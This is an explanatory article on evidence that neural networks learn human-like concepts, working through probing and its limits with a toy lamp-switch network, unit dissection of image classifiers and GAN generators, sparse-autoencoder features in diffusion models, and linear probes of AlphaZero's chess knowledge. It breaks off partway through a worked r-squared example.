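# Evidence that machine-learning models learn human-like concepts

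## What it means for a network to have a human concept

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through many small arithmetic steps. Its numerical settings, called weights, come from training on examples rather than from a programmer. Researchers have found quantities inside trained networks that match things people have words for, such as trees and doors in a program that generates pictures, or the safety of the king in AlphaZero, a chess system that learned by playing against itself. According to AI Impacts' short reference page *Do neural networks learn human concepts?*, how far such matches go is an open question.

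*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2021) argues that faithful explanations of a network's decisions would be largely impossible if its internal quantities bore no resemblance to human concepts. People could still give a plausible explanation in human terms, but it would not describe the network's computation.

"The network has the concept of a tree" can mean several things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. A very small network is enough to show the differences.

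### A lamp with two switches

A staircase lamp has one switch at the bottom and one at the top, and it is lit when exactly one switch is up. A network receives two inputs, *a* and *b*, and has to output whether the lamp is lit. The input *a* is 1 when the lower switch is up and 0 when it is down, and *b* is defined the same way for the upper switch.

One network that does this first computes three numbers, *a*, *b* and the product *ab*, and then uses them to compute its output, *a* + *b* − 2*ab*. An activation is a number that a network computes for a given input. The three activations here form a layer, which is one stage of the computation, and each of the three places in the layer is a unit. An ordinary unit can compute the product. It takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, adds a constant and replaces a negative result with zero. If the sum is *a* + *b* and the constant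 is −1, the unit gives 1 when both switches are up and 0 otherwise, which equals *ab*.

A weighted combination of the three units in the middle layer, with weights 1, 1 and −2, gives the state of the lamp, which no single unit does. Such a combination is called a direction. Real networks have room for far more directions. Each of the twenty AlphaZero layers that McGrath and colleagues studied has 16,384 activations.

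Directions also let a layer store more concepts than it has units. For example, two units can store three concepts if each concept has its own arrow in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and the units record the horizontal and vertical position. When only one concept is present, measuring along its arrow gives 1, and measuring along either of the others gives −½, which a cut-off at zero removes. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and both units read zero, so the scheme suits concepts that rarely occur together. Neither unit stands for a single concept, since the horizontal unit rises with one concept and falls with the other two. This arrangement is called superposition. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) name it as a cause of units that respond strongly to several apparently unrelated things.

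### Concepts as functions

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function that assigns a number to every input the network could receive. One of their examples is 1 when the player to move has a bishop on the light squares and another on the dark squares, and 0 otherwise. Other concepts are graded, such as a score for how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other side's. "The lamp is lit" is also such a function, with four possible inputs and the values 0, 1, 1, 0.

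Because the definition doesn't mention networks or minds, a researcher can compute the concept's value for any input and then look for a match inside the network. The definition is also very permissive. Even for the lamp, there are sixteen ways to assign 0 or 1 to the four switch positions, and people have names for only some of them. In what follows, a human concept is one that people use and can specify.

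The words "can specify" restrict the definition, because a researcher has to settle on one formula even where experts differ, as two grandmasters may about how safe a king is. McGrath and colleagues took many of their formulas from Stockfish, a conventional chess program, and acknowledge that the choice is arbitrary. The definition also omits some differences that matter to people. "Triangle with three equal sides" and "triangle with three equal angles" have the same value for every triangle, so they count as one concept, even though a pupil has to learn that they are equivalent. Barez and colleagues prefer a looser definition, in which a concept is a reusable unit of information that may have no natural human description. By that definition, a network can contain coherent concepts even if it fails every test for human ones.

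### Why information is not enough

Researchers usually look for a concept by training a probe. They run the network on many inputs, record one layer's activations, and train a small, separate model to predict the concept's value from them. If the probe succeeds on inputs that were not in its training data, the layer evidently contains information about the concept.

This is a much weaker result than it sounds, because the input contained that information already. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, says that for a concept *C*, an input *X* and any computation *f* on that input,

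I(*C*; *f*(*X*)) ≤ I(*C*; *X*).

Here I is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A layer computes its output from the input, so it can preserve or lose information about a concept but cannot add any. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied the theorem to the language network BERT. They showed that if no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. They concluded that probing for linguistic properties may not be well grounded, and that the field needed a proper account of "ease of extraction".

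Ease of extraction is what changes between the lamp network's input and its middle layer. The rule for the lamp is the logical operation "exclusive or", and the four cases are these:

| *a* | *b* | *ab* | *a* + *b* − 2*ab* | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | lit |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | lit |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | off |

Suppose a probe receives only *a* and *b*, computes a weighted sum, *pa* + *qb* + *r*, and classifies the lamp as lit when the sum is above zero. The two lit cases require *p* + *r* > 0 and *q* + *r* > 0, which add up to *p* + *q* + 2*r* > 0. The two dark cases require *r* ≤ 0 and *p* + *q* + *r* ≤ 0, which add up to *p* + *q* + 2*r* ≤ 0. Both cannot hold, so no choice of weights works. If a unit in the middle layer supplies *ab*, the probe can compute *a* + *b* − 2*ab*, which is above zero exactly when the lamp is lit. The middle layer adds no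 information, since the switch positions already determine the lamp's state, but it lets a weighted sum recover that state.

The lamp is a toy example, but the operation also occurs in image classifiers. AI Impacts quotes a 2020 study by Olah and colleagues that reported small groups of connected units that compute AND, OR or XOR over visual features.

Several papers have proposed measures of how easily information can be extracted. *Conditional probing* (2021) counts only the information that a specified class of readers can use. By this measure, an encrypted message carries very little information for a reader limited to weighted sums, and a function that decrypts the message creates usable information. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) measures information relative to a learning agent, and processing can add information by this measure too. Both measures depend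 on the reader. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several fields use the word "representation", similarly says that an encrypted file could be said to represent its contents only for those who have the key and the means to use it.

Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate of how much information is present. That is right if the goal is to measure the amount of information. But by their own theorem, that amount cannot exceed what the raw input already holds, and a powerful probe may compute the concept itself instead of reading it from the network. McGrath and colleagues chose weak probes for this reason. A probe that only takes a weighted sum has a further justification in artificial networks, because the next layer's units also begin with a weighted sum and so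 can pick up in one step what the probe can read. A concept that such a probe can predict is called linearly decodable.

A good score is evidence about the effect of training only if it beats the scores from the raw input and from the untrained network. A layer with random weights computes many new quantities from its input, and with enough units, some weighted sum of them will happen to reproduce exclusive or.

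### Six claims that a match can support

When a researcher reports that a network has a concept, the report may amount to any of the following.

| Claim | Test that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The concept is decodable from a layer | A probe of any kind, scored on inputs kept out of its training |
| The layer encodes it simply | A linear probe or a single unit, compared with the raw input and an untrained network |
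| The network uses it | An intervention: change the activations and observe the output |
| The match is valid on unfamiliar inputs | New inputs on which the concept parts company with whatever usually goes with it |
| Different networks share it | The same tests on separately trained networks |
| The network organises it as people do | A comparison of the network's similarities with people's |

None of these claims entails the one below it. The lamp's input shows that a decodable concept need not have a simple encoding. Baker and colleagues describe a natural example in the eye, where signals from the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but in a form that takes a good deal of further processing to read.

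A network may also encode a concept simply without using it. If we change only the last step of the lamp network so that the output reports the lower switch, *a*, a linear probe on the middle layer still recovers the state of the lamp perfectly, but the output doesn't depend on it. This seems to be common in trained networks. *ICON decomposition* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that probes recover concepts irrelevant to a network's task, and that removing a decodable property often leaves the predictions unchanged. Some researchers don't use the word "represents" in such cases. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) says that a part of a network represents a concept only if the part is active when the concept is present and removing or altering the part changes the concept's role in the prediction. Baker and colleagues see no need to choose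 between the weaker and stronger notions, since they serve different research, but it is important to know which one a result supports.

Interventions can be hard to interpret. The crudest is ablation, which sets an activation to zero. Ablating the *ab* unit in the original lamp network leaves the output correct for three inputs but changes it to 2 when both switches are up. This shows that the output depends on the unit, but 2 is not a state of the lamp, and no position of the switches produces the activations 1, 1, 0. McGrath and colleagues raise the same concern about AlphaZero, that an intervention may push a network so far from its normal conditions that the results are incoherent. A researcher can avoid this by copying in the whole layer's activations from another input, but that copies information about both the switches and the lamp, so it cannot isolate the effect of either. Editing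 the input cannot isolate the lamp either, because turning it on or off requires moving a switch.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains what successful probes and interventions show, using a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests as an example. A successful probe shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer. A successful intervention shows that altering the layer changes how often the chatbot refuses under the conditions tested. It does not show that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompt.

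In the lamp example, a single unit can pass every test for a concept and still hold something else. Suppose that every test takes place with the upper switch down. The unit that holds *a*, the position of the lower switch, then matches the lamp perfectly, and changing that unit changes the output just as "the lamp is lit" predicts. But when the upper switch is up, the match reverses, and the lamp is lit exactly when *a* is 0.

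Quine (1951) observed in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that the terms "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are perhaps true of exactly the same creatures, yet differ in meaning. If so, a probe trained on animal photographs labeled for hearts would learn the same weights if the photographs were labeled for kidneys, because the labels would be identical. A concept that takes nearly the same values as the intended one on the inputs tested is a confounder. More data of the same kind will not expose it, and in this example only an animal with one organ but not the other would.

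Even on the right test cases, accuracy is sometimes too coarse to show whether a probe measures only the intended concept. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives an example. Let *T* be 1 when a restaurant review praises the service and 0 otherwise, and let *N* be the same for praise of the food. One probe's score equals *T*, and another's equals *T* + ½*N*. On the second probe, reviews that praise the service score at least 1 and all others score at most ½, so both probes separate the two groups without error on any mix of reviews. But changing only the remarks about the food from praise to criticism lowers the second probe's score by ½ and leaves the first's unchanged. Klein found differences of this sort between equally accurate probes of real language models. Researchers can detect them by holding the intended concept fixed, varying its likely confounders one at a time, and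 checking whether the score changes.

Even a match that passes all these tests is evidence about only one network. Another network can solve the lamp problem with two middle units, one active only when the lower switch alone is up and the other only when the upper switch alone is up, and add the two. It gives the same answers as the product network, but the two networks differ on the concept "both switches are up". The product network has a unit that matches this concept on every possible input, and its answers depend on that unit. In the network with two middle units, both switches up and both switches down produce the same activations, 0 and 0, so no probe of those units, however powerful, could tell the two cases apart. Only comparing separately trained networks of realistic size can show whether they tend towards the same concepts.

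Finally, networks that share a concept may still group inputs differently from people. The standard way to test this is representational similarity analysis. As Baker and colleagues describe it, researchers measure the distance between each pair of inputs in one system's activations, do the same for a second system, and compare the two sets of distances. People's similarity judgements can replace the second system. In the product network, the state of the lamp is linearly decodable, and every copy of the network shares it. Yet of the four combinations of switch positions, the two farthest apart in its middle layer are both switches up and both switches down. Anyone sorting the combinations by whether the stairs are lit would put those two together.

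## Single units that match objects: trees and doors in image generators

A single unit is the simplest place to look for a human concept. Image networks suit this search because people can mark exactly where in a picture a concept applies. Most of the networks in this section are convolutional, so each unit computes the same weighted sum at every position in the picture, and its activations form a grid called an activation map. If the high values lie on trees across many pictures, the unit matches the concept "tree".

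### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) turned this idea into a measurement. They ran image classifiers on pictures whose pixels people had labeled with colors, textures, materials, objects and parts of objects. For each unit, they took the positions with the highest 0.5 percent of its activations and scored from 0 to 1 how closely those positions matched the pixels labeled for each of 1,197 concepts. They counted a unit as a detector of its best-matching concept if that concept's score exceeded 0.04.

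Human raters gave the automatic labels moderate support. The researchers had trained AlexNet, an early classifier, to recognise types of place, and people could interpret 194 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer. Raters accepted the automatic label for 71 percent of these units and a person's label for 91 percent.

The paper also tested whether single units are special at all. Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that units were no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. If so, a tree unit is unremarkable, since almost any direction in the layer would match something. Bau and colleagues therefore rotated the activation space of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, replacing its 256 units with 256 new directions at right angles to one another. With only two units, one active on trees (*t*) and one on lamps (*l*), a rotation by 45 degrees gives

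(*t* + *l*)/√2 and (*t* − *l*)/√2,

and both of these mix trees with lamps. The rotation loses nothing, because the next layer can reverse it and then compute as before, so the rotated network gives exactly the same answers. But the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 percent.

The units of this network are unusually interpretable directions, and its ability to classify doesn't explain why. Training conditions also affect interpretability. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales each layer's activations, made AlexNet slightly more accurate (50.5 percent against 50.0) but clearly less interpretable. The rotation test compares units only with random directions, so a well-chosen direction could still match a concept better than any unit does.

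A unit's match with an object also doesn't show that the classifier uses the unit. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* criticizes Network Dissection on this point, and suggests that removing all 37 airplane units from one classifier would probably hardly impair its ability to detect airplanes. Researchers had already debated whether networks rely on such units. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) discusses an earlier finding that removing units selective for one class reduced overall accuracy no more than removing other units.

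Overall accuracy is a poor measure of what a unit does. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed units from a classifier called VGG-16 and measured the effect on accuracy separately for each of its 365 scene types. The four units whose removal most harmed the recognition of ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4 to 64.0 percent. Without the 20 most important units, it fell to 53.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, while accuracy over all 365 types fell only from 53.3 to 52.6 percent. When the researchers kept those 20 units and removed the other 492 in the layer, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7 percent.

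This is good evidence that the classifier relies on a few units for each type of scene. It is weaker evidence that the labels describe what the units do, since the researchers picked units by how much removing them hurt the classifier and looked up the matching concepts afterwards. Nobody showed that every unit labeled "snow" detects snow.

### Overlap between a unit and an object

A classifier learns from labels, and a label such as "runway" may push it towards a concept such as "airplane". Image generators offer a cleaner case. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, has two networks that are trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called the latent vector, into a picture, and the other network is trained to distinguish such pictures from real photographs. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied generators that were each trained on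 photographs of one kind of scene, such as churches, kitchens or living rooms. The photographs had no labels for trees or doors, although people had chosen them and sorted them by scene.

A generator computes its activations before the picture exists, so a tree unit cannot detect a tree and can at most help to draw one. Each layer's activations determine everything in the finished picture, so they must contain the information about its objects. Bau and colleagues asked whether the information about an object is in a few identifiable units or spread over the whole layer.

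Generated pictures come without human labels, so they used a segmentation network, a separate program that has learned from human-labeled pictures to name the object at each pixel. For each generated picture, they enlarged a unit's activation map to the size of the picture and marked the pixels where it exceeded a threshold. Let *M* be this set of pixels and *S* the set that the segmentation network labels with concept *c*. The match between unit *u* and the concept is their intersection over union:

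IoU(*u*, *c*) = E|*M* ∧ *S*| / E|*M* ∨ *S*|.

The bars denote the number of pixels, ∧ means "in both sets", ∨ means "in at least one", and E is the average over generated pictures. A score of 1 means the two sets always coincide, and a score of 0 means they never overlap.

Suppose that a picture has 4 × 4 pixels and that the unit's map has 2 × 2 positions, with activations 0.9 and 0.2 in the top row and 0.3 and 0.1 in the bottom row. The simplest way to enlarge the map is to copy each value into a 2 × 2 block of pixels (the researchers used a smoother method). With a threshold of 0.5, only the top left block remains. If the trees cover five pixels, the comparison may look like this:

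| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | unit only | both | tree only | neither |
| Row 2 | both | both | tree only | neither |
| Row 3 | neither | neither | neither | neither |
| Row 4 | neither | neither | neither | neither |

Three pixels are in both sets and six are in at least one, so the score is 3/6 = 0.5. If trees cover four pixels in a second picture and the unit stays below the threshold everywhere in it, the score over both pictures is (3 + 0)/(6 + 4) = 0.3, because the formula averages the numerator and the denominator separately before dividing. Missed trees lower the score even if the unit is never active in the wrong place.

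The threshold affects the result a good deal. *Network Dissection* used the same percentage for every unit, but *GAN Dissection* used a separate sample of pictures to choose a threshold for each pair of unit and concept. The chosen threshold maximises I/H, where I is the mutual information between "this pixel is above the threshold" and "this pixel has the label", and H is the total uncertainty about the two together.

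### Which layers contain the objects

One unit in the third layer of the dining-room generator matched tables with a score of 0.34. The tables differed in color, material, viewpoint and clutter, so the unit wasn't just following one pattern of pixels. In the same layer, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of tables. A unit in the living-room generator matched sofas with a score of 0.29, and 65 of the 512 units in that generator's fourth layer matched sofas. The method doesn't show whether the sofa units do the same job or different parts of it.

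What units match depends strongly on their layer. In the living-room generator, almost no units in the first convolutional layer matched objects, apart from two that tended to match the ceiling. Many units in layers 4 to 7 matched objects and their parts, while units from layer 10 onwards mostly matched materials, edges and colors. Units that matched parts were especially common in the kitchen generator that Bau and colleagues examined in 2020, where 41 units in the fifth layer matched parts of objects and only 19 matched whole objects.

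The tree units are in the generator's fourth layer, not in its latent vector, which is the random input and has 512 numbers in these generators. The fourth layer has 512 units on an 8 × 8 grid, or 32,768 activations. The latent vector determines the whole picture, including the trees, but that doesn't mean it contains a variable for trees. Even one layer after the latent vector, hardly any units matched objects. Other researchers have changed latent vectors directly and observed how the picture changes, which is a separate kind of experiment.

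Matching units also became more common as training went on, and better generators had more of them. When the network that evaluates the pictures was given statistics about whole batches of them, the pictures became more realistic, and the number of types of object, part and material with a matching unit rose by more than 40 percent. Better performance doesn't always come with greater interpretability, though, since the two moved in opposite directions when batch normalization was used in AlexNet, where performance was measured by accuracy.

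### Forcing units off and on

A unit may overlap with trees without having any part in drawing them. To find out, Bau and colleagues intervened in the middle of the computation. They either ablated a set of units, forcing their activations to zero, or inserted it, forcing each activation to a fixed high value, namely the unit's average where the object is present. The later layers then finished the picture, and the segmentation network measured the result. The average causal effect of a set of units *U* on a concept *c* is

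δ(*U* → *c*) = E[*s*(inserted)] − E[*s*(ablated)],

where *s* is 1 at a location that has the label *c* and 0 elsewhere, and E averages over pictures and locations. If trees cover 30 percent of the locations with the units forced on and 5 percent with them forced off, the difference is 25 percentage points. The researchers also divide by the object's normal share of the picture, so that rare objects such as doors are comparable with common ones.

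Objects usually depend on several units, and there are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512, too many to try. The method gives each unit a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how far to force it. It starts from the overlap scores and adjusts the weights step by step to increase the average causal effect, with a penalty that keeps them small. The 20 units with the largest weights form the final set, which is the same for every picture. For trees, these sets removed more than equally large sets chosen by overlap alone, so the units that match an object best are not always the ones that have the largest effect on it.

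In a generator of conference rooms, ablating a set of 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows, depending on which set was chosen. The same method only made tables and chairs smaller and sparser. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms but hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned which objects a scene must have, such as chairs in a conference room and a window in a bedroom. That may be right, but the result would look much the same if more than 20 units helped draw bedroom windows. Their later paper gives some support for this second explanation. The activity of one unit in the kitchen generator predicted with 78.2 percent accuracy whether a picture would have a large window, but the unit was inactive in many pictures that had one.

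In the best-known case, from 2020, Bau and colleagues studied a network that generates pictures of churches. They ablated the 20 units in its fourth layer that overlapped most with trees, and the number of tree pixels in 10,000 random pictures fell by 53.3 percent. The buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had been. The researchers take this as a strong sign that the generator had already computed the hidden part of the building. The result also fits a more modest explanation, in which later layers no longer receive the signal for a tree and draw what usually stands next to a church wall. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to look for the hidden wall in the activations before the ablation. About half of the tree pixels remained, so these 20 units are not the only cause of trees in the pictures. The same paper also found tree units in a scene classifier,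 and tree units are now cited as an example of different networks arriving at the same concepts.

The effect of door units depends on their surroundings. *GAN Dissection* activated the same 20 door units at single positions in pictures of churches. On a building, this often produced a door whose size, material and orientation suited the wall, and it worked best where there was already a window or bricks. In the sky or on a tree, it produced no door. The researchers traced the change through the generator and found that it affected later layers more near buildings than near trees and sky, with the effect peaking around layer 12. They could not say how the later layers suppress an unsuitable door.

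This complicates the label, because high activations in the door units lead to a door only if the context allows one. "A door if the context allows one" is a different concept from "there is a door here", but the two have nearly the same values when the generator runs normally. They differ clearly only when someone forces an unnatural combination of activations.

Bau and colleagues also found units that went with ugly distortions rather than objects. They picked out 20 of these in about ten minutes by looking at the pictures that most strongly activated each unit in the fourth layer. Ablating the 20 units removed the distortions and left the rest of the picture unchanged. The Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, fell from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human judges preferred the repaired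 picture to the original 72.4 percent of the time, compared with 49.9 percent for random ablations. The comparison used pictures that strongly activated the 20 units, so the average picture from this generator would have improved less.

### How good the matches are

A unit can only receive a label that is among the segmentation network's categories. One unit in the living-room generator was consistently active on the white bars above and below letterboxed pictures, but it got no confident label because the network has no category for them. To compare the automatic labels with human descriptions, Bau and colleagues asked people to describe all 512 units of that layer in one or two words. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions agreed. The automatic method gave a confident label to 154 of these, and 104 of those labels matched the word people had used. Most of the others were slightly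 more or less specific than the human descriptions, and raters accepted 149 of the 154 automatic labels as accurate.

In the five failures, people had seen the 20 pictures that activated the unit most strongly, while the algorithm had used 1,000. For example, one unit seemed to respond to sofas in the top 20 pictures, but across the larger sample it was mostly active on ceilings, so the human label was less complete than the algorithm's.

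Segmentation networks also make mistakes. Bau and colleagues report that the one in the 2020 paper overlaps with human labels for objects by only 23.4 percent on average, which limits what a unit's agreement with it can show. It can also fail completely on badly distorted pictures. In an older GAN that draws bedrooms, the method matched units to "sky", "ground" and "building", but these matches disappeared when the researchers excluded units associated with unrealistic pictures.

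*GAN Dissection* counts a unit as matching a class if their overlap is above 0.05 and their pixel accuracy is above 0.75. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels on which unit and label agree, including all those where neither is present. Both conditions are easy to meet, even for a unit unrelated to the class. Suppose that a unit marks a tenth of each picture, at places that have nothing to do with sofas, and that sofas also cover a tenth. By chance, the two areas share 1 percent of the pixels and together cover 19 percent, so the overlap is 1/19, or about 0.053. Unit and label agree on 82 percent of the pixels, so the unit would count as a match for sofas.

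Position can inflate the score further. Sofas tend to stand in the lower half of a picture, so a unit that is active there will overlap with them regardless of what it computes. A count such as 65 sofa units therefore shows only how many units passed a lenient test. The table unit's 0.34 is much harder to get by chance. Even if tables and the unit's marked area each covered half of every picture, unrelated positions would give only 0.33. The human ratings are also reassuring, since people seldom rejected the labels they saw, but the raters saw only units that people had already found easy to describe.

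A low overlap score doesn't always mean that a unit is a poor detector. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* objects that even the best units in the Network Dissection examples reach an overlap of only 30 percent, and that few exceed 4 percent. But that method marks only the 0.5 percent of positions where a unit is most active. If a concept covers a tenth of all pixels, the score cannot exceed 5 percent, even if every marked position lies on the object. One unit in VGG-16 had an overlap of only 9 percent with airplanes, yet Bau and colleagues could use its peak activation to tell airplanes from other objects in an unfamiliar set of photographs with 85.6 percent accuracy. In the GAN experiments, the fourth layer's 8 × 8 grid also limits the score, because each position covers 32 × 32 pixels and cannot trace the outline of a tree. The paper's other objection, that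 only about a quarter of the concepts in the collection had any matching unit, is harder to answer.

A unit may also follow a rule that no single word expresses. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) used AND, OR and NOT to combine concepts into formulas describing the last 512 convolutional units of a scene classifier. Their search starts with single concepts, extends the ten best formulas by one concept, keeps the ten best results and repeats. For one unit, the closest single concept was "bullring", with an overlap of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts, which covered baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds but excluded football fields, raised the overlap to 0.17. The unit evidently responds to sports grounds in general.

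The average overlap across all units rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten. Some rise was bound to happen, because a search that allows longer formulas can still return a short one. The paper's inspection of 128 units is more informative. It classed 69 percent as having learned a meaningful combination and 31 percent as responding to at least some unrelated things. Of the 88 meaningful units, 50 had formulas whose words belong together, such as types of tower. Another 28 followed a visual pattern without an obvious common word. For example, the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a detector of vertical rails, for which the labeled pictures had no category. The other ten were narrower than any single concept, such as water that is not blue.

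These formulas are approximations too. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that the search can miss the best formula. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, add that the formulas describe only a unit's highest activations. Mu and Andreas studied a classifier, so their results don't show that the tree units in a GAN follow compound rules. But if the tree units did, a dictionary of single words would not reveal it.

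### Concepts in diffusion models

Most leading image generators of recent years are diffusion models rather than GANs. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps, usually guided by a written prompt. Research on these models has largely moved from single units to directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations *h* as a sum

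*h* ≈ *s*₁*f*₁ + *s*₂*f*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*f*ₙ.

The directions *f*, called features, come from a large learned set, and nearly all the coefficients *s* are zero for any given input. Nobody specifies human concepts beforehand, so a person or a program has to work out afterwards what each feature matches.

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained sparse autoencoders on four blocks of layers in SDXL Turbo, a fast diffusion model, using activations from 1.5 million prompts. In their main version, each block has 5,120 features, of which at most 160 are active at any one position. To test the features, the researchers generated two pictures from the same noise and nearly the same prompt, for example one of a pig and one of a bunny. While the bunny picture was forming, they subtracted some of the bunny's features and added some of the pig's. A good feature should add something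 recognisable from the pig without changing the rest of the picture. The autoencoder features allowed finer transfers than either single units or adding the difference in all activations at once. For this purpose, then, single units were not the best directions to use, a question the 2017 rotation test had left open.

Features in one block worked best for adding, removing or changing objects, while those in another worked best for changing color, background and style. The same features worked without further training in SDXL, the model SDXL Turbo is derived from, which needs more steps to make a picture. Surkov and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders for FLUX Schnell, which has a different design called a diffusion transformer. *TIDE* (2025) adapts the method to diffusion transformers.

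A diffusion model builds its picture over many steps, so a concept may matter at some steps and not others. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) used separate sparse autoencoders to study the beginning, middle and end of a 50-step process in Stable Diffusion v1.4. They labeled features much as GAN Dissection labels units, by checking whether a feature's active region overlaps with objects that a vision program finds in the finished picture. These labels let them predict the rough layout of the final picture before the first step was complete, when the model's estimate of the picture still showed nothing recognizable.

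For the prompt "An apple in a basket", they then strengthened the apple features in the bottom right quarter of the picture and suppressed them elsewhere, and the apples appeared in that quarter. Such changes to the layout worked only in the early steps of the process. In the middle steps, interventions could still change the style, and by the end they could change only small details of texture. An ablation at a late step would therefore wrongly suggest that the apple features don't affect where the apples appear.

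These results are weaker evidence than the GAN experiments of what a network learns without being given names for things, because the prompt contains the word "apple" and both groups studied the parts of the model where the prompt enters the computation. Tinaz and colleagues expected guidance from language to bring the features closer to human concepts.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a sparse autoencoder is not guaranteed to learn the particular concept a researcher wants to study, which is a problem for anyone trying to remove that concept from a model. *CASL* (2026) addresses this by using labeled examples of concepts that people have specified. After training a sparse autoencoder on a diffusion model, it uses these examples to fit a linear mapping between selected features and the concepts, which is similar to training a linear probe. It then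 changes the activations to check the effect on the picture.

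## Concepts that can be read out linearly: chess knowledge in AlphaZero

The image networks described so far learned from pictures that people had taken, sorted or labeled, so human choices in the data may explain why they match human concepts. By contrast, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, and nothing in its training rewarded human-like moves. It also became far stronger than any person, so its network could have come to evaluate positions in ways that no person does.

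McGrath and colleagues chose AlphaZero for both reasons. They note that the earlier networks with human-like concepts did not outperform people, and may have been easy to interpret only because they were relatively simple. AlphaZero does reflect some human choices. Its designers gave it the rules of chess and laid out its layers like a chessboard, and the researchers used the training settings that produced the strongest player. But none of this includes the idea that a queen is worth more than a pawn, or that an exposed king is in danger. If the network contains such concepts, it did not copy them from human games. It may also contain concepts that people lack, which *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* investigates.

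### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network's input is 119 grids of 8 × 8 numbers, which describe the current position, the seven before it, and details such as castling rights. One grid, for example, has a 1 on every square where the player to move has a pawn and a 0 everywhere else. Twenty layers follow, each with 256 channels on an 8 × 8 grid, or 16,384 activations per layer. Every layer after the first adds what it computes to the previous layer's activations, so information can also pass through largely unchanged.

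The network computes two outputs from its last layer. The policy output gives a probability for each possible move. The value output is a number between −1 and 1 that predicts the result for the player to move, where −1 is a loss and 1 is a win.

The search procedure, called Monte Carlo tree search, uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. During self-play, it runs 800 simulations before each move and produces move probabilities that are usually better than the network's own. Training then adjusts the network's weights to move the policy output towards the search probabilities and the value output towards the final result of the game. The first games are random because the network starts with random weights. Self-play switches to the latest network after every 1,000 training steps, so the training data improves as the network gets stronger.

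McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero for a million steps and saved copies of the network along the way. They examined the network without search. The network alone is weaker than the full system, whose superhuman strength comes from combining the network with search.

### Fitting the probes

The Stockfish formulas come from Stockfish 8, an older version of the program. Its 93 scores cover features such as material (the total value of the pieces), mobility, threats and king safety, as well as the overall evaluation. The king safety formula, for example, counts the pieces that attack squares near the king and the pawns that shelter it. The researchers wrote another 116 concepts themselves. Most of these are more specific, such as whether the player to move is in check, how many isolated pawns a side has, or whether the player can capture the opponent's queen.

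The positions used to compute the concepts and activations came from 100,000 games in ChessBase, a database of human games. For each graded concept, a probe was trained on 100,000 different positions and tested on 30,000 others. For yes-or-no concepts, half of the positions were examples of the concept and half were not, which left only 50,363 training positions for the rarest concept.

The probes are linear. With 16,384 weights to adjust, each could easily pick up accidental patterns. The researchers therefore chose the weights *w* and the constant *b* to minimise

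average squared error + λ(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*b*|).

The number λ controls how strongly large weights are penalized. If an activation barely improves the prediction, giving it a nonzero weight would increase the penalty more than it reduces the error, so the fitting procedure sets that weight to zero. The resulting probe is sparse, meaning that it uses only a small part of the layer. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe converts the weighted sum into a probability, but the formula for the error and the penalty is the same.

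The team fitted a separate probe for every concept, layer and saved network. They compared the scores with those from the raw input and the untrained network. As a third control, they trained probes to predict random numbers. These probes scored zero everywhere, so a probe cannot score well just by memorising positions. All the probes for a concept use the same positions, so a difference between two layers or two training steps must come from the network.

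For graded concepts, the score is the coefficient of determination,

*r*² = 1 − Σ(*c* − *g*)² / Σ(*c* − *c̄*)²,

where *c* is the concept's true value in a test position, *g* is the probe's prediction and *c̄* is the average true value. Suppose that a mobility concept has these values in four positions:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
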